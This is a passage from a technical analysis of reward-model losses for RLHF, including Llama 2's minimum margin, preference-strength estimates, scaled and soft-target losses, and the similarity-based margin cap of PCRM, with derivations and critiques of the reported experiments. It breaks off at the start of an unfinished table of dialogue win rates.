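The margins raise accuracy most on the clearest pairs, by 1.3 points with the small values and 1.6 with the large ones. On the closest pairs, accuracy with the large values is 0.2 points lower than with no margin and 0.7 lower than with the small values. The average gain of half a point is close to the sampling error. Meta held out 1,000 test pairs from each of 14 batches, and even on all 14,000, an accuracy of 62.5% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. But all three models were tested on the same pairs,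 which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that.

Giving up some accuracy on close pairs may be worthwhile, since *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on distinct responses matters most for improving the chat model. But the margin term also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and more strongly as m increased. The paper recommends more work on calibrating rewards because reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) can be sensitive to such shifts.

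### Why a minimum margin sets no upper limit

With m in the loss, the slope becomes

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\sigma(m - \Delta).$$

This slope is always negative, like that of the ordinary loss, so the margin still grows without limit. For a single pair with a single label, the calculation in the previous section now gives Δ + e^(Δ−m) = t + e^(−m), and late in training Δ is close to m + log t. At t = 1,000 the margin is 6.9 without m, 7.9 with m = 1 and 9.9 with m = 3.

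The term makes margins depend on the rating, which the ordinary loss cannot do. But the dependence weakens during training, because m adds a fixed amount to a margin that keeps growing. At t = 10, a pair with m = 3 has a margin of 4.7 and a pair with m = 0 has a margin of 2.2, a ratio of 2.1. By t = 1,000, the ratio has fallen to 1.4. Developers who train for one epoch therefore probably benefit more from the ratings than those who train for longer.

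When labellers disagree about a pair, a finite best margin still exists, but m raises it. Suppose that a share p of the labels favour the first response and that all labels have the same m. The pushes in the two directions balance when

$$p\,\sigma(m-\Delta) = (1-p)\,\sigma(m+\Delta).$$

| Agreement | Best Δ without m | Best Δ with m = 1 | Best Δ with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
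| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

A pair with 75% agreement ends up with a learned margin of 1.78 when m = 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin predicts 86% agreement, and the learned margin for m = 3 predicts 98%. The scores of a reward model trained this way are therefore no longer log-odds of agreement, and they tend to overstate it. A pair that splits labellers 60 to 40 should rarely get the top rating, but it sometimes will when a single annotator supplies both the label and the rating.

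### Estimating m without graded ratings

Many preference datasets record only which response won. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, replace the missing ratings with an estimate from ten reward models trained on the same data in different random orders. They average the ten score margins for each pair, call the result preference strength, and use it as m. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. This means that the models, on average, scored the rejected response higher on those pairs, even though they had trained on the human labels.

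To check the measure, the team had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, on 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and on only 16.4% of the 500 weakest. The team also divided the training data into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each:

- The weakest two groups, with negative strength, produced reward models that did worse than chance.
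- The next two groups produced models with an accuracy of about 50%.
- The other six groups produced much better models, but the strongest group did not produce the best one. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose.

The team suspects that the strongest pairs contain simple patterns that a model can learn without learning much about quality. For these pairs, the margin term alone helped only a little, and it worked best with label smoothing, which makes the labels slightly less certain.

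Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that an adaptive margin almost always helps, but their longer experiments are less favourable. With the full training set, the accuracy of both the margin model and the ordinary one on the original validation set peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. Both models' accuracy also fluctuated on validation data that GPT-4 had relabelled or confirmed. When the team trained policies using PPO without a KL penalty, divergence from the starting model rose rapidly late in training under both reward models. It rose steadily under three other reward models, for which the team had reversed or softened suspect labels. Two of those three also used the margin, so the stability evidently came from correcting the labels rather than from the margin.

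The slope of the loss suggests why. (The paper's printed formula puts m outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, but the surrounding explanation fits the form used in *Llama 2*.) One HH-RLHF pair about studying for a test has a strength of −5.86, probably because its label is wrong. If m is set to this value, the push towards that label is 0.5 when the model's margin is −5.86, compared with nearly 1 under the ordinary loss. The term therefore halves the push, whereas switching the label would reverse it. At the other end, a refusal to give out a singer's home address has a strength of 9.16, three times the largest m in *Llama 2*. Since m comes from the margins of ordinary reward models, any inflation in those margins carries over to m.

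Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, find that the margins of ordinary reward models cluster around zero, which they take as a sign that the models cannot tell better responses from worse ones. This is the opposite of Zhou and colleagues' complaint. Qin and colleagues first had GPT-4 rate pairs from HH-RLHF on a four-level scale like Meta's and used the ratings as the margin m. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had rated and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH-RLHF test set.

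Their own method needs no ratings because it uses the average margin in each training batch, μ, as m for every pair whose margin is below μ. Pairs above the average keep the ordinary loss. If the average is 2, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.88 instead of 0.50 for a pair with a margin of 0, and stays at 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3.

This method takes little compute, but it reverses the logic of the Llama 2 term. Meta set m to zero for close pairs, whereas here a pair with similar reward-model scores gets the extra push, whether or not the responses really differ. So does a mislabelled pair that the model ranks against its label. μ also increases as margins grow, which raises the minimum.

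### Asking which preference is stronger

People may find it easier to compare two preferences than to put a number on one. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, collect labels of this kind: given that A beats B and C beats D, which win is clearer? If the first is clearer, the margin of the second pair becomes the minimum margin for the first:

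$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \text{sg}[\Delta_{\text{weak}}]).$$

The stop-gradient operator sg makes the optimiser treat the weaker pair's margin as a constant. Without it, the model could lower the loss by ranking the weaker pair the wrong way round.

They tested the idea with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to an implicit score, which is β times the logarithm of the policy's probability of giving a response divided by the starting model's.

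Training in this form was unstable. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the unstable gradients to unbounded margins, which made the loss fluctuate and could make it explode. Feedback is a plausible mechanism, because the stronger pair in one comparison can be the weaker pair in another, so each gain in its margin raises the minimum in the other. To stabilise training, they clip m to the range from 0 to 10 and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the policy so that it cannot change abruptly. Clipping limits only the required minimum, so Δ can still grow past 10.

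The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored each response. The score differences served as the true margins. "Win rate" is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained policy's response higher than ordinary DPO's.

| Training method | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
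| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | |
| Constant m = 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| True margin as m | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| True margin as a weight on the loss | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Preference comparisons, each pair used equally | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Preference comparisons, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The most accurate model did not write the best responses. Using each pair equally often made the model much better at close pairs but worse at clear ones. Random comparisons more often have a clear preference on the stronger side, and they produced the best policy without improving accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that fitting weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones makes generated responses worse, which agrees with Meta's view that accuracy on distinct responses matters most.

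In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from 5,000 pairs. The win rate was 65%, against 58% for the true margin, although accuracy was no better than with ordinary DPO. Because the judge in both experiments was a reward model, these win rates are weaker evidence than human comparisons.

### Preference strength as a weight or a soft target

Developers can also use the strength of a preference without subtracting it from the score margin. One way is to multiply the loss by it:

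$$L = -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this as the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. It has the same effect as showing the model a pair with m = 3 three times as often as a pair with m = 1.

Another way is to change the label. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the difference in quality between two responses into a target probability q = σ(γm), where γ is a scaling factor, and train the model to predict it:

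$$L = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The slope is σ(Δ) − q, which is zero at Δ = γm. The table compares the losses for m = 1 and γ = 1.

| Loss | Slope for one label | Best Δ with one label | Best Δ with 75% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −σ(−Δ) | infinite | 1.10 |
| Minimum margin | −σ(m − Δ) | infinite | 1.78 |
| Scaled | −m σ(−Δ) | infinite | 1.10 |
| Soft target | σ(Δ) − σ(γm) | 1.00 | 0.47 |

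Only the soft target limits the margin of a pair with one label, because it penalises gaps above γm as well as below it. Its value for 75% agreement is too low because disagreement is counted twice, once in the target and again in the conflicting labels. The limit depends on γ, which Kim and colleagues tune by validation accuracy. For a quality difference of 3, the best margin is 1.5 with γ = 0.5 and 6.6 with γ = 2.2, at which point the target is almost a hard label.

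The scaled loss leaves the best margin at 1.10 because it multiplies both sides of the balance by the same number, if the labels for both responses have the same m. A minimum margin of 3 multiplies the push by about 20 (e³) on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap, but changes almost nothing on a badly misranked pair. Scaling the loss by 3 triples the push on both, so relatively more of its effect goes to correcting mistakes than with a minimum margin.

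*HelpSteer2-Preference* contains the cleanest comparison of the ordinary, minimum-margin and scaled losses. Three to five annotators judged most pairs of responses on a scale from "slightly better" (1) to "much better" (3) in either direction. The team combined the three most similar judgements and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner, which left 6,766 pairs for training. The reward models started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, either directly or after training to predict helpfulness ratings. The comparison uses accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher.

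| Loss | Started from the language model | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Minimum margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

In the first column, the minimum margin gained nothing overall. It raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6% but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8% and on the hardest chat pairs, which pair a good response with a great one, from 80.3% to 78.5%. The drop on those chat pairs resembles the one Meta saw with large values of m, but with the second starting point, accuracy on them rose by 0.9 points. The gain of 0.3 points in the second column is smaller than the sampling error, which is about half a point or more. The evidence for the scaled loss is stronger, since it beat the ordinary loss by 1.2 and 1.0 points.

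The losses may rank differently when judged by the policy's performance. In the DPO experiments of Chittepu and colleagues, using the true margin as a weight gave slightly higher accuracy on test pairs than using it as a minimum, but a much lower win rate (53.7% against 61.3%). DPO on a small model is not the same as reinforcement learning with a large reward model, but the result is a reason not to choose between these losses by accuracy alone.

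Kim and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback with either the ordinary loss or soft targets. Soft targets raised average RewardBench accuracy from 63.6% to 65.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model gained 5.3 points on hard chat pairs but lost 6.1 on reasoning. They then used each reward model to pick the best of n responses to questions from MT-bench, a chat benchmark in which GPT-4 grades responses from 1 to 10.

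| Responses to choose from | 2B, ordinary loss | 2B, soft targets | 7B, ordinary loss | 7B, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.147 | 5.066 | 7.353 | 7.347 |
| 64 | 5.186 | 5.106 | 7.403 | 7.425 |
| 256 | 5.163 | 5.278 | 7.403 | 7.447 |

When selecting from more responses, the reward model's errors are more likely to affect the choice. The ordinary models stopped improving at 64 responses, while the soft-target models continued to improve up to 256. Kim and colleagues interpret this as greater resistance to over-optimisation. The pattern fits that interpretation, but the differences are about a tenth of a point or less, and the soft-target models were slightly worse at 16 responses.

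In their DPO experiments, the validation margins of ordinary DPO rose sharply in the third epoch and its MT-bench score fell, while soft targets kept the margins moderate and the score rose. On older human preference data, soft targets also reduced the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.10.

The method needs a quality score for each response. When there are no scores, Kim and colleagues propose estimating the difference in quality from how similar the two responses are. In UltraFeedback, responses tended to be less similar when GPT-4's scores for them were further apart, but the scatter was wide.

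### Llama 3 and later open reward models

Meta dropped the minimum margin in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the reward model has the same training objective as Llama 2's, except that the margin term is removed "as we observe diminishing improvements after data scaling". The sentence gives no figures, and it describes the margin as becoming less helpful rather than harmful.

There are two likely explanations. With more data, a reward model can learn the strength of a preference from how consistently similar responses win, so the ratings add less. Meta also removed pairs with similar responses before training, and the ratings of the remaining pairs presumably varied less. If m is nearly the same for every pair, it barely distinguishes large differences from small ones. In the DPO experiments above, a constant m of 1 left accuracy unchanged.

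Later open reward models have mostly omitted a minimum margin too, judging by their published losses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the scaled loss for its 70-billion-parameter reward models and cites the earlier comparison as the reason for preferring it to both the ordinary and the minimum-margin loss. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, uses the ordinary loss. Its developers dealt with close pairs by excluding those with equal or nearly equal responses from the data.

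*AdaJudge* (2026) reports that two widely used text models from 2024, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, were also trained with the ordinary loss. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) applies it to models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, and Lambert still treats it as the canonical choice.

Recent progress seems to come more from data than from the margin term. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its reward models, trained on a large dataset that people and AI systems curated together, outperformed all earlier ones on average across seven benchmarks. Some developers have moved to generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trains these with reinforcement learning, so there is no ranking loss from which to subtract a margin.

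## Capping the margin by length ratio and similarity

A minimum margin leaves the score gap free to grow. PCRM, the method of Zhou and colleagues, limits that growth with the second term of its loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(\Delta^* - \Delta).$$

This term is close to zero when Δ is far below the cap Δ* and rises almost linearly once Δ is well above it.

Margins that depend on similarity are older than reward models. *APLOT* (2025) reports that metric learning, where a model learns distances between items, uses such margins to set how far apart different classes should lie, but that few researchers have tried them on preference data. PCRM also differs from those methods by using similarity to hold scores together instead of pushing them apart.

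### The slope and the turning point

The slope of the capped loss is

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta - \Delta^*) - \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The second part is the slope of the ordinary loss, which widens the gap. The first part comes from the cap and narrows it. Because the sigmoid always increases, the two can cancel only when Δ − Δ* = −Δ, which gives the turning point

$$\Delta = \frac{\Delta^*}{2}.$$

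Zhou and colleagues call Δ* the maximum margin, but training starts to reduce the margin once it exceeds Δ*/2. The loss is symmetric about Δ*/2, so a pair with Δ = Δ* has the same loss as a pair with Δ = 0. A developer who wants margins to stop at 3 has to set Δ* to 6.

The table gives the slopes for a cap of 5. A negative slope means that training widens the gap.

| Score margin Δ | Slope of the ordinary loss | Slope with Δ* = 5 |
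|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.493 |
| 1 | −0.269 | −0.251 |
| 2 | −0.119 | −0.072 |
| 2.5 | −0.076 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.047 | +0.072 |
| 5 | −0.007 | +0.493 |

The two losses are nearly the same below a margin of about 1, so the cap matters mainly in long training. For a single pair that starts at a margin of 0 and trains continuously, the margin at t = 10 is 2.0 with the cap and 2.2 without it. At t = 100 the margins are 2.5 and 4.6, and at t = 1,000 they are 2.5 and 6.9.

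With a target probability of 0.924, the soft targets of Kim and colleagues also put the optimal margin at 2.5, but they correct an inflated margin much more gently. At Δ = 5 the soft-target slope is 0.069, about a seventh of the slope with the cap. As the margin grows, the soft-target slope never exceeds 0.076, while the capped slope approaches 1. A cap therefore corrects a reward model's existing inflated margins more strongly, but it also does more damage if a large margin was correct.

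Unlike the ordinary loss, the capped loss has a finite optimum even when pairs share weights. In the model with a single trainable linear layer w, the capped loss on a pair goes to infinity as its margin becomes very large or very negative, so making w longer eventually raises the loss. The loss is also convex, so each training pair has a single best margin. These margins need not equal the turning points, because all the pairs share the same weights.

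Ranked lists create a similar compromise. If a labeller ranks three responses A, B and C, and every pair has a cap of 5, then each pair should differ by 2.5. All three pairs can't do so, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The total loss is lowest when A and B differ by 1.67, B and C by 1.67, and A and C by 3.33.

### Computing the cap from similarity

The formula for the cap is

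$$\Delta^* = \frac{\beta_1}{\text{Sim} + \beta_2} + \beta_3,$$

where Sim is the similarity of the two responses, between 0 and 1. The three constants have nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues fix β₂ at 0.001, just to avoid division by zero, so two constants matter. The sum β₁ + β₃ is roughly the cap for a pair with a similarity of 1. β₁ sets how quickly the cap rises as similarity falls: close to 1, a drop of 0.01 raises the cap by about β₁/100. The sum has to stay above zero. Otherwise the turning point of the most similar pairs would be negative, and training would teach the model to score the rejected response higher.

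The first measure of similarity is the length ratio, the length of the shorter response divided by that of the longer:

$$\text{Sim}_{\text{length}} = \frac{\min(\phi(y_1), \phi(y_2))}{\max(\phi(y_1), \phi(y_2))},$$

where φ(y) is the length of response y. Responses of 80 and 100 words have a ratio of 0.8, whatever they say.

The second measure uses BERT, a small pretrained model that turns text into vectors. BERT reads the prompt with each response in turn, and the developer takes the vector at a special marker at the start of the text. With E₁ and E₂ for the two vectors, the embedding similarity is

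$$\text{Sim}_{\text{embedding}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{E_1 \cdot E_2}{\|E_1\|\,\|E_2\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and the arccosine recovers the angle itself. Vectors in the same direction have a similarity of 1, vectors at right angles 0.5, and opposite vectors 0. Zhou and colleagues call this measure cosine similarity, but it differs from the plain cosine, and the difference affects the cap. An angle of 18 degrees has a cosine of 0.951 and an embedding similarity of 0.9. With their constants, the cap is 7.20, but using the plain cosine in the formula would give 6.01.

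The published constants (β₁, β₂, β₃) are 10, 0.001 and −5 for the length ratio, and 20, 0.001 and −15 for embedding similarity. The table below gives the resulting caps, and its last column shows the preference the reward model predicts for a pair at its turning point.

| Measure | Similarity | Cap Δ* | Turning point | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio | 1 | 4.99 | 2.50 | 92% |
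| Length ratio | 0.9 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 95% |
| Length ratio | 0.75 | 8.32 | 4.16 | 98% |
| Length ratio | 0.5 | 14.96 | 7.48 | 99.9% |
| Embedding similarity | 1 | 4.98 | 2.49 | 92% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.95 | 6.03 | 3.02 | 95% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.9 | 7.20 | 3.60 | 97% |

These caps are loose for a method meant to keep similar responses close in score. The loss still widens the margin between two nearly identical responses until it reaches about 2.5, although a margin of 1.6 would roughly match how often InstructGPT's labellers agreed. Zhou and colleagues also tried constants with β₁ + β₃ equal to 7, 3 and 1. With a sum of 1, the loss would stop widening the margin for the most similar pairs at about 0.5, which gives a predicted probability of 62% that the chosen response is preferred.

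The embedding cap also varies little from pair to pair. In Zhou and colleagues' published plots, embedding similarity runs from 0.9 to 1, so the turning point of the least similar pair is only about 1.4 times that of the most similar. The length ratio runs from 0.4 to 1, and the turning points differ by a factor of four, but for most of that range the length cap is too high to matter. Under the ordinary loss, a single pair would need about 1,800 units of training time to reach a margin of 7.48, the turning point for a ratio of 0.5, compared with about 14 units to reach 2.5. In effect, the length cap restrains only pairs of similar length.

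### Pairs on which labellers disagree

The turning point is the best margin only when all the labels for a pair favour the same response. If a share p of the labels favour the first response and the rest favour the second, the best margin is the one at which

$$\sigma(\Delta) + p\,\sigma(\Delta - \Delta^*) - (1-p)\,\sigma(-\Delta - \Delta^*) = p.$$

Without the two middle terms, this is the ordinary condition that the predicted probability should equal the rate of agreement.

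| Agreement | Best Δ, ordinary loss | Best Δ with Δ* = 5 | Best Δ with Δ* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.84 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.43 | 4.59 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.50 | 7.50 |

A cap of 5 lowers the best margin only from 1.10 to 1.03 for pairs with 75% agreement, but nearly halves it for pairs with 99% agreement. The cap therefore mostly affects pairs on which people agree, or seem to agree because the dataset has a single label for each. It is useful when the agreement is only apparent, but when the agreement is real, it reduces the ratio of the margin at 99% agreement to the margin at 75% from 4.2 to 2.4.

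### Is the derivation sound?

Zhou and colleagues derive the loss from the probability that the gap lies between 0 and the cap, Δ*. They write it as the probability that the gap is above 0, σ(Δ), multiplied by the probability that it is below the cap, σ(Δ* − Δ). This multiplication assumes that the two events are independent, but they are not, because any gap above the cap is also above 0.

A correct version starts from one source of noise. Suppose that a labeller perceives a gap D, equal to Δ plus random noise with a logistic distribution, and picks the first response whenever D is above 0. This is the Bradley-Terry model in another form. The same noise now decides whether D is above 0 and whether it is below Δ*, so

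$$P(0 < D < \Delta^*) = \sigma(\Delta) + \sigma(\Delta^* - \Delta) - 1.$$

Probabilities of this kind are standard in ordinal regression, the statistics of ordered labels such as "mild" and "severe". Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014), in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, prove that the corresponding loss is convex, and one step of their proof puts the expression over a common denominator. The same step here gives

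$$\sigma(\Delta) + \sigma(\Delta^* - \Delta) - 1 = (1 - e^{-\Delta^*})\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(\Delta^* - \Delta).$$

For Δ = 1 and Δ* = 5, the correct probability is 0.713 and the product is 0.718. The correct probability equals the product times 1 − e^(−Δ*), which does not depend on Δ. Taking the logarithm turns this factor into an additive constant, which drops out of the gradient. So although the independence assumption is wrong, a reward model trained with the correct probability would take exactly the same steps. This result depends on the logistic distribution. With the normal distribution of the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the turning point would stay the same but the gradients would differ.

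The loss is also older than PCRM. *Continuously Generalized Ordinal Regression for Linear and Deep Models* (2022) sets out both forms and calls the product form the immediate-threshold loss. PCRM is the special case with a lower threshold at 0 and an upper one at Δ*. A minimum margin instead moves the lower threshold from 0 to m, which *When Distance Distracts* (2025) describes as shifting the decision boundary for each pair.

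On this interpretation, the turning point is halfway to the cap because the midpoint of an interval is the value most likely to produce an observation inside it. Under the model, when Δ = 2.5 and Δ* = 5, there is a 7.6% chance that a labeller would prefer the other response and the same chance that the perceived gap would exceed the cap.

A more serious weakness is that the loss assumes information the labeller never gave. In ordinal regression every label is a category, whereas in PCRM's data the labeller records only that one response is better. The developer's formula adds "by less than Δ*", and the reward model trains on both claims as if the labeller had made them. Whether that helps depends entirely on how well similarity tracks the strength of people's preferences, which the derivation does not address.

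The missing observations also make the cap hard to learn. Zhou and colleagues would like to learn such constraints from data instead of setting them by hand, but raising Δ* always lowers their loss, so a trainable cap would grow without limit. Ordinal regression learns its thresholds, but it needs examples in every category. Graded ratings like those Meta collected for *Llama 2* would provide these examples, but PCRM was meant to avoid the expense of collecting them.

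### The cap and the margins in the published plots

The cap's effect on training depends on the size of the margins. Zhou and colleagues plot the score margin against similarity for a dialogue task, with and without the cap, and the margin axis runs from 0 to 0.4 in every plot. The lowest turning point under their constants is 2.49, about six times the axis maximum.

The next table shows what percentage of the ordinary loss's push towards a wider gap is cancelled by the embedding cap. The values are calculated from the slope formula and the published constants. Above 100%, training narrows the gap.

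| Score margin Δ | Similarity 1 (Δ* = 4.98) | Similarity 0.9 (Δ* = 7.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 41% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 256% | 31% |

If the plotted margins are differences between raw scores, the cap reduces the gradient from the most similar dialogue pairs by about 2% and never reverses its direction. This is equivalent to lowering the learning rate by about 2% for those pairs and by less for the others.

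The plots probably show raw scores. Their axis label uses the same symbol as the margin in the loss. The plots for a summarisation task have the same label but run up to 3 or 4, which would be odd if the scores had been rescaled to a common range. Zhou and colleagues built PCRM on DeepSpeed-Chat, a public training library, and a Chinese walk-through of its code, *DeepSpeed-Chat RLHF 阶段代码解读(1)*, shows the scores entering the loss without rescaling.

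Zhou and colleagues note that the capped plots have fewer points in the upper right corner, where similar pairs have large margins, and conclude that the constraint is effective. But a 2% change in the gradient could hardly have produced a visible difference. The scale of the two reward models' scores could differ for other reasons, since the models came from separate training runs and the team kept the best of three epochs from each. The conclusion could still hold if the plotted pairs are test pairs, which the paper does not specify, because the margins on training pairs may have been large enough for the cap to matter.

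On the summarisation task, the cap could have had a real effect. A pair with a margin of 3 is past its turning point if its embedding similarity is above 0.95, and a pair with a margin of 4 is past it if its length ratio is above 0.77. The plots extend far enough to include such pairs.

### Extension to direct preference optimisation

Zhou and colleagues also add the cap to DPO, whose margins can grow in the same way, and call the result PCDPO. With y₁ for the preferred response and y₂ for the rejected one, the margin between DPO's implicit scores is Δ = βh, where

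$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}.$$

The PCDPO loss is then

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta h) - \log \sigma(\Delta^* - \beta h).$$

On a pair with one label, ordinary DPO increases h without limit, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues describe this failure for deterministic preferences. With the cap, the best h is Δ*/(2β), which is finite and decreases as β increases, so β again controls how far the policy moves on that pair.

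With a cap of 5 and β = 0.1, the turning point is h = 25, where the policy has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 72 billion. This is less extreme than it looks, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are words or word fragments). If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one's probability does not change, each token needs to become only about 28% more likely. With β = 0.5, the turning point is h = 5, and the odds rise by a factor of 148.

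The cap limits only the difference between the two log-ratios, so the policy can lower the probability of both responses and still reach the turning point, as long as it lowers that of the rejected one more. Training starts from h = 0 on every pair, where a cap of 5 reduces the DPO gradient by only 1.3%, so PCDPO and DPO begin almost identically and diverge only on pairs whose margins become large. How soon that happens depends on Δ* and β, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the β they used for PCDPO or separate constants for its cap.

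## How the length and similarity caps performed in experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested PCRM on dialogue and summarisation. In most comparisons, policies trained with a similarity or length cap did slightly better than those trained without one. The gains are about as large as the random variation expected in tests of this size, and two control runs on summarisation did so badly that they are hard to interpret.

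### Tasks, controls and judges

Zhou and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions and responses, for the dialogue task. They had 10,000 examples to fine-tune a language model, 10,000 preference pairs to train the reward models and 20,000 further prompts to train policies with PPO. For summarisation, they used 92,900 preference pairs and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries.

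The experiments compared five reward models for each task. One used the ordinary loss, one used a cap based on embedding similarity, and one used a cap based on length ratio. The other two were controls, one with the same cap for every pair and one with a random cap for each pair. The controls should show whether the information in the cap matters or whether any cap would do. However, the paper doesn't give the value of the fixed cap or the range of the random ones.

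GPT-4 and PandaLM, an open model trained to compare responses, judged the dialogue policies on 805 instructions. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, so the judges never compared two policies directly. GPT-4 also judged the summaries, and neither task had human judges.

### Reward-model accuracy

| Reward model | Dialogue accuracy | Correct pairs if the test set has 750 | Summarisation accuracy |
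|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 54.93% | 412 | 72.20% |
| Random cap | 54.13% | 406 | 71.70% |
| Fixed cap | 54.40% | 408 | 71.70% |
| Length cap | 55.87% | 419 | 72.50% |
| Similarity cap | 56.53% | 424 | 72.60% |

Zhou and colleagues report no standard errors or significance tests, and they do not give the size of the dialogue test set. It was probably 750 pairs, because 22 of the 25 dialogue accuracies they publish correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 750, which would be very unlikely by chance.

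On that assumption, the model with the similarity cap ranked 12 more pairs correctly than the uncapped model, and the one with the length cap ranked 7 more. The models were tested on the same pairs, so the uncertainty in these gains depends on how often they disagreed. If a capped model and the uncapped model ranked 150 of the 750 pairs differently, the standard error of the gain would be about 12 pairs, as large as the best gain. That gain would reach two standard errors only if the two models disagreed on 36 pairs or fewer, which is unlikely when both are only slightly more accurate than chance.

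The summarisation gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points are smaller than the standard error of each accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested on a random tenth of 50,700 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points.

The low accuracy on dialogue also helps explain why the plotted dialogue margins stay below 0.4. If a reward model ranks 55% of pairs correctly and gives every pair the same gap, its loss is lowest at a gap of 0.2. AlpacaFarm was therefore a poor test of a method for restraining large margins.

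### The choice of constants

Zhou and colleagues tried ten combinations of β₁ and β₃, the constants that set the cap. For each combination, the table also gives the lowest turning point, which occurs for response pairs with a similarity of 1.

| β₁ | β₃ | Lowest turning point | Accuracy, similarity cap | Accuracy, length cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | 3.5 | 54.79% | 55.87% |
| 10 | −5 | 2.5 | 55.73% | 55.87% |
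| 10 | −7 | 1.5 | 53.92% | 55.33% |
| 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 52.26% | 51.60% |
| 20 | −13 | 3.5 | 53.73% | 55.33% |
| 20 | −15 | 2.5 | 56.53% | 55.73% |
| 20 | −17 | 1.5 | 54.80% | 55.47% |
| 20 | −19 | 0.5 | 55.20% | 55.20% |
| 30 | −25 | 2.5 | 54.80% | 55.60% |
| 40 | −35 | 2.5 | 55.60% | 55.07% |

The headline accuracies for the two caps, 56.53% and 55.87%, are the best figures in their columns. This suggests that Zhou and colleagues chose the constants on the same data they used to report the results. If so, the headline figures are too high, because the best of ten noisy results will usually be above its true value.

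Picking the best of ten results could account for the similarity cap's apparent gain. The cap's ten accuracies average 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The uncapped model scores slightly higher, at 54.93%, and only four of the ten beat it. The best of ten random draws with that average and spread would be about 56.6% on average, almost exactly the reported 56.53%.

The length cap's best result is lower than the similarity cap's, but its results are more consistent. Nine of its ten settings beat the uncapped model, by one to seven pairs. But all nine comparisons use the same uncapped model, so one unlucky training run without a cap would produce the same pattern.

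Zhou and colleagues suggest that a loose cap has too little effect and a tight one conflicts with learning the ranking. The results for β₁ = 10 fit this explanation, since the tightest setting is the worst in both columns. But loosening a cap should move accuracy towards that of the uncapped model, not below it. When the similarity cap is loosened from β₃ = −15 to −13 at β₁ = 20, accuracy falls from 56.53% to 53.73%, which is 1.2 points below the uncapped model. Random variation between training runs is the more likely explanation.

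They used the same constants for summarisation, so those results are probably free of this selection effect. They acknowledge they do not know how to find suitable constants for a new task or dataset, and leave open whether other features of the responses would work as well.

### Dialogue policies

The first table below gives the win rates after PPO, and the second gives those for DPO and PCDPO, its capped version.

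| Reward model for PPO | PandaLM win rate | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
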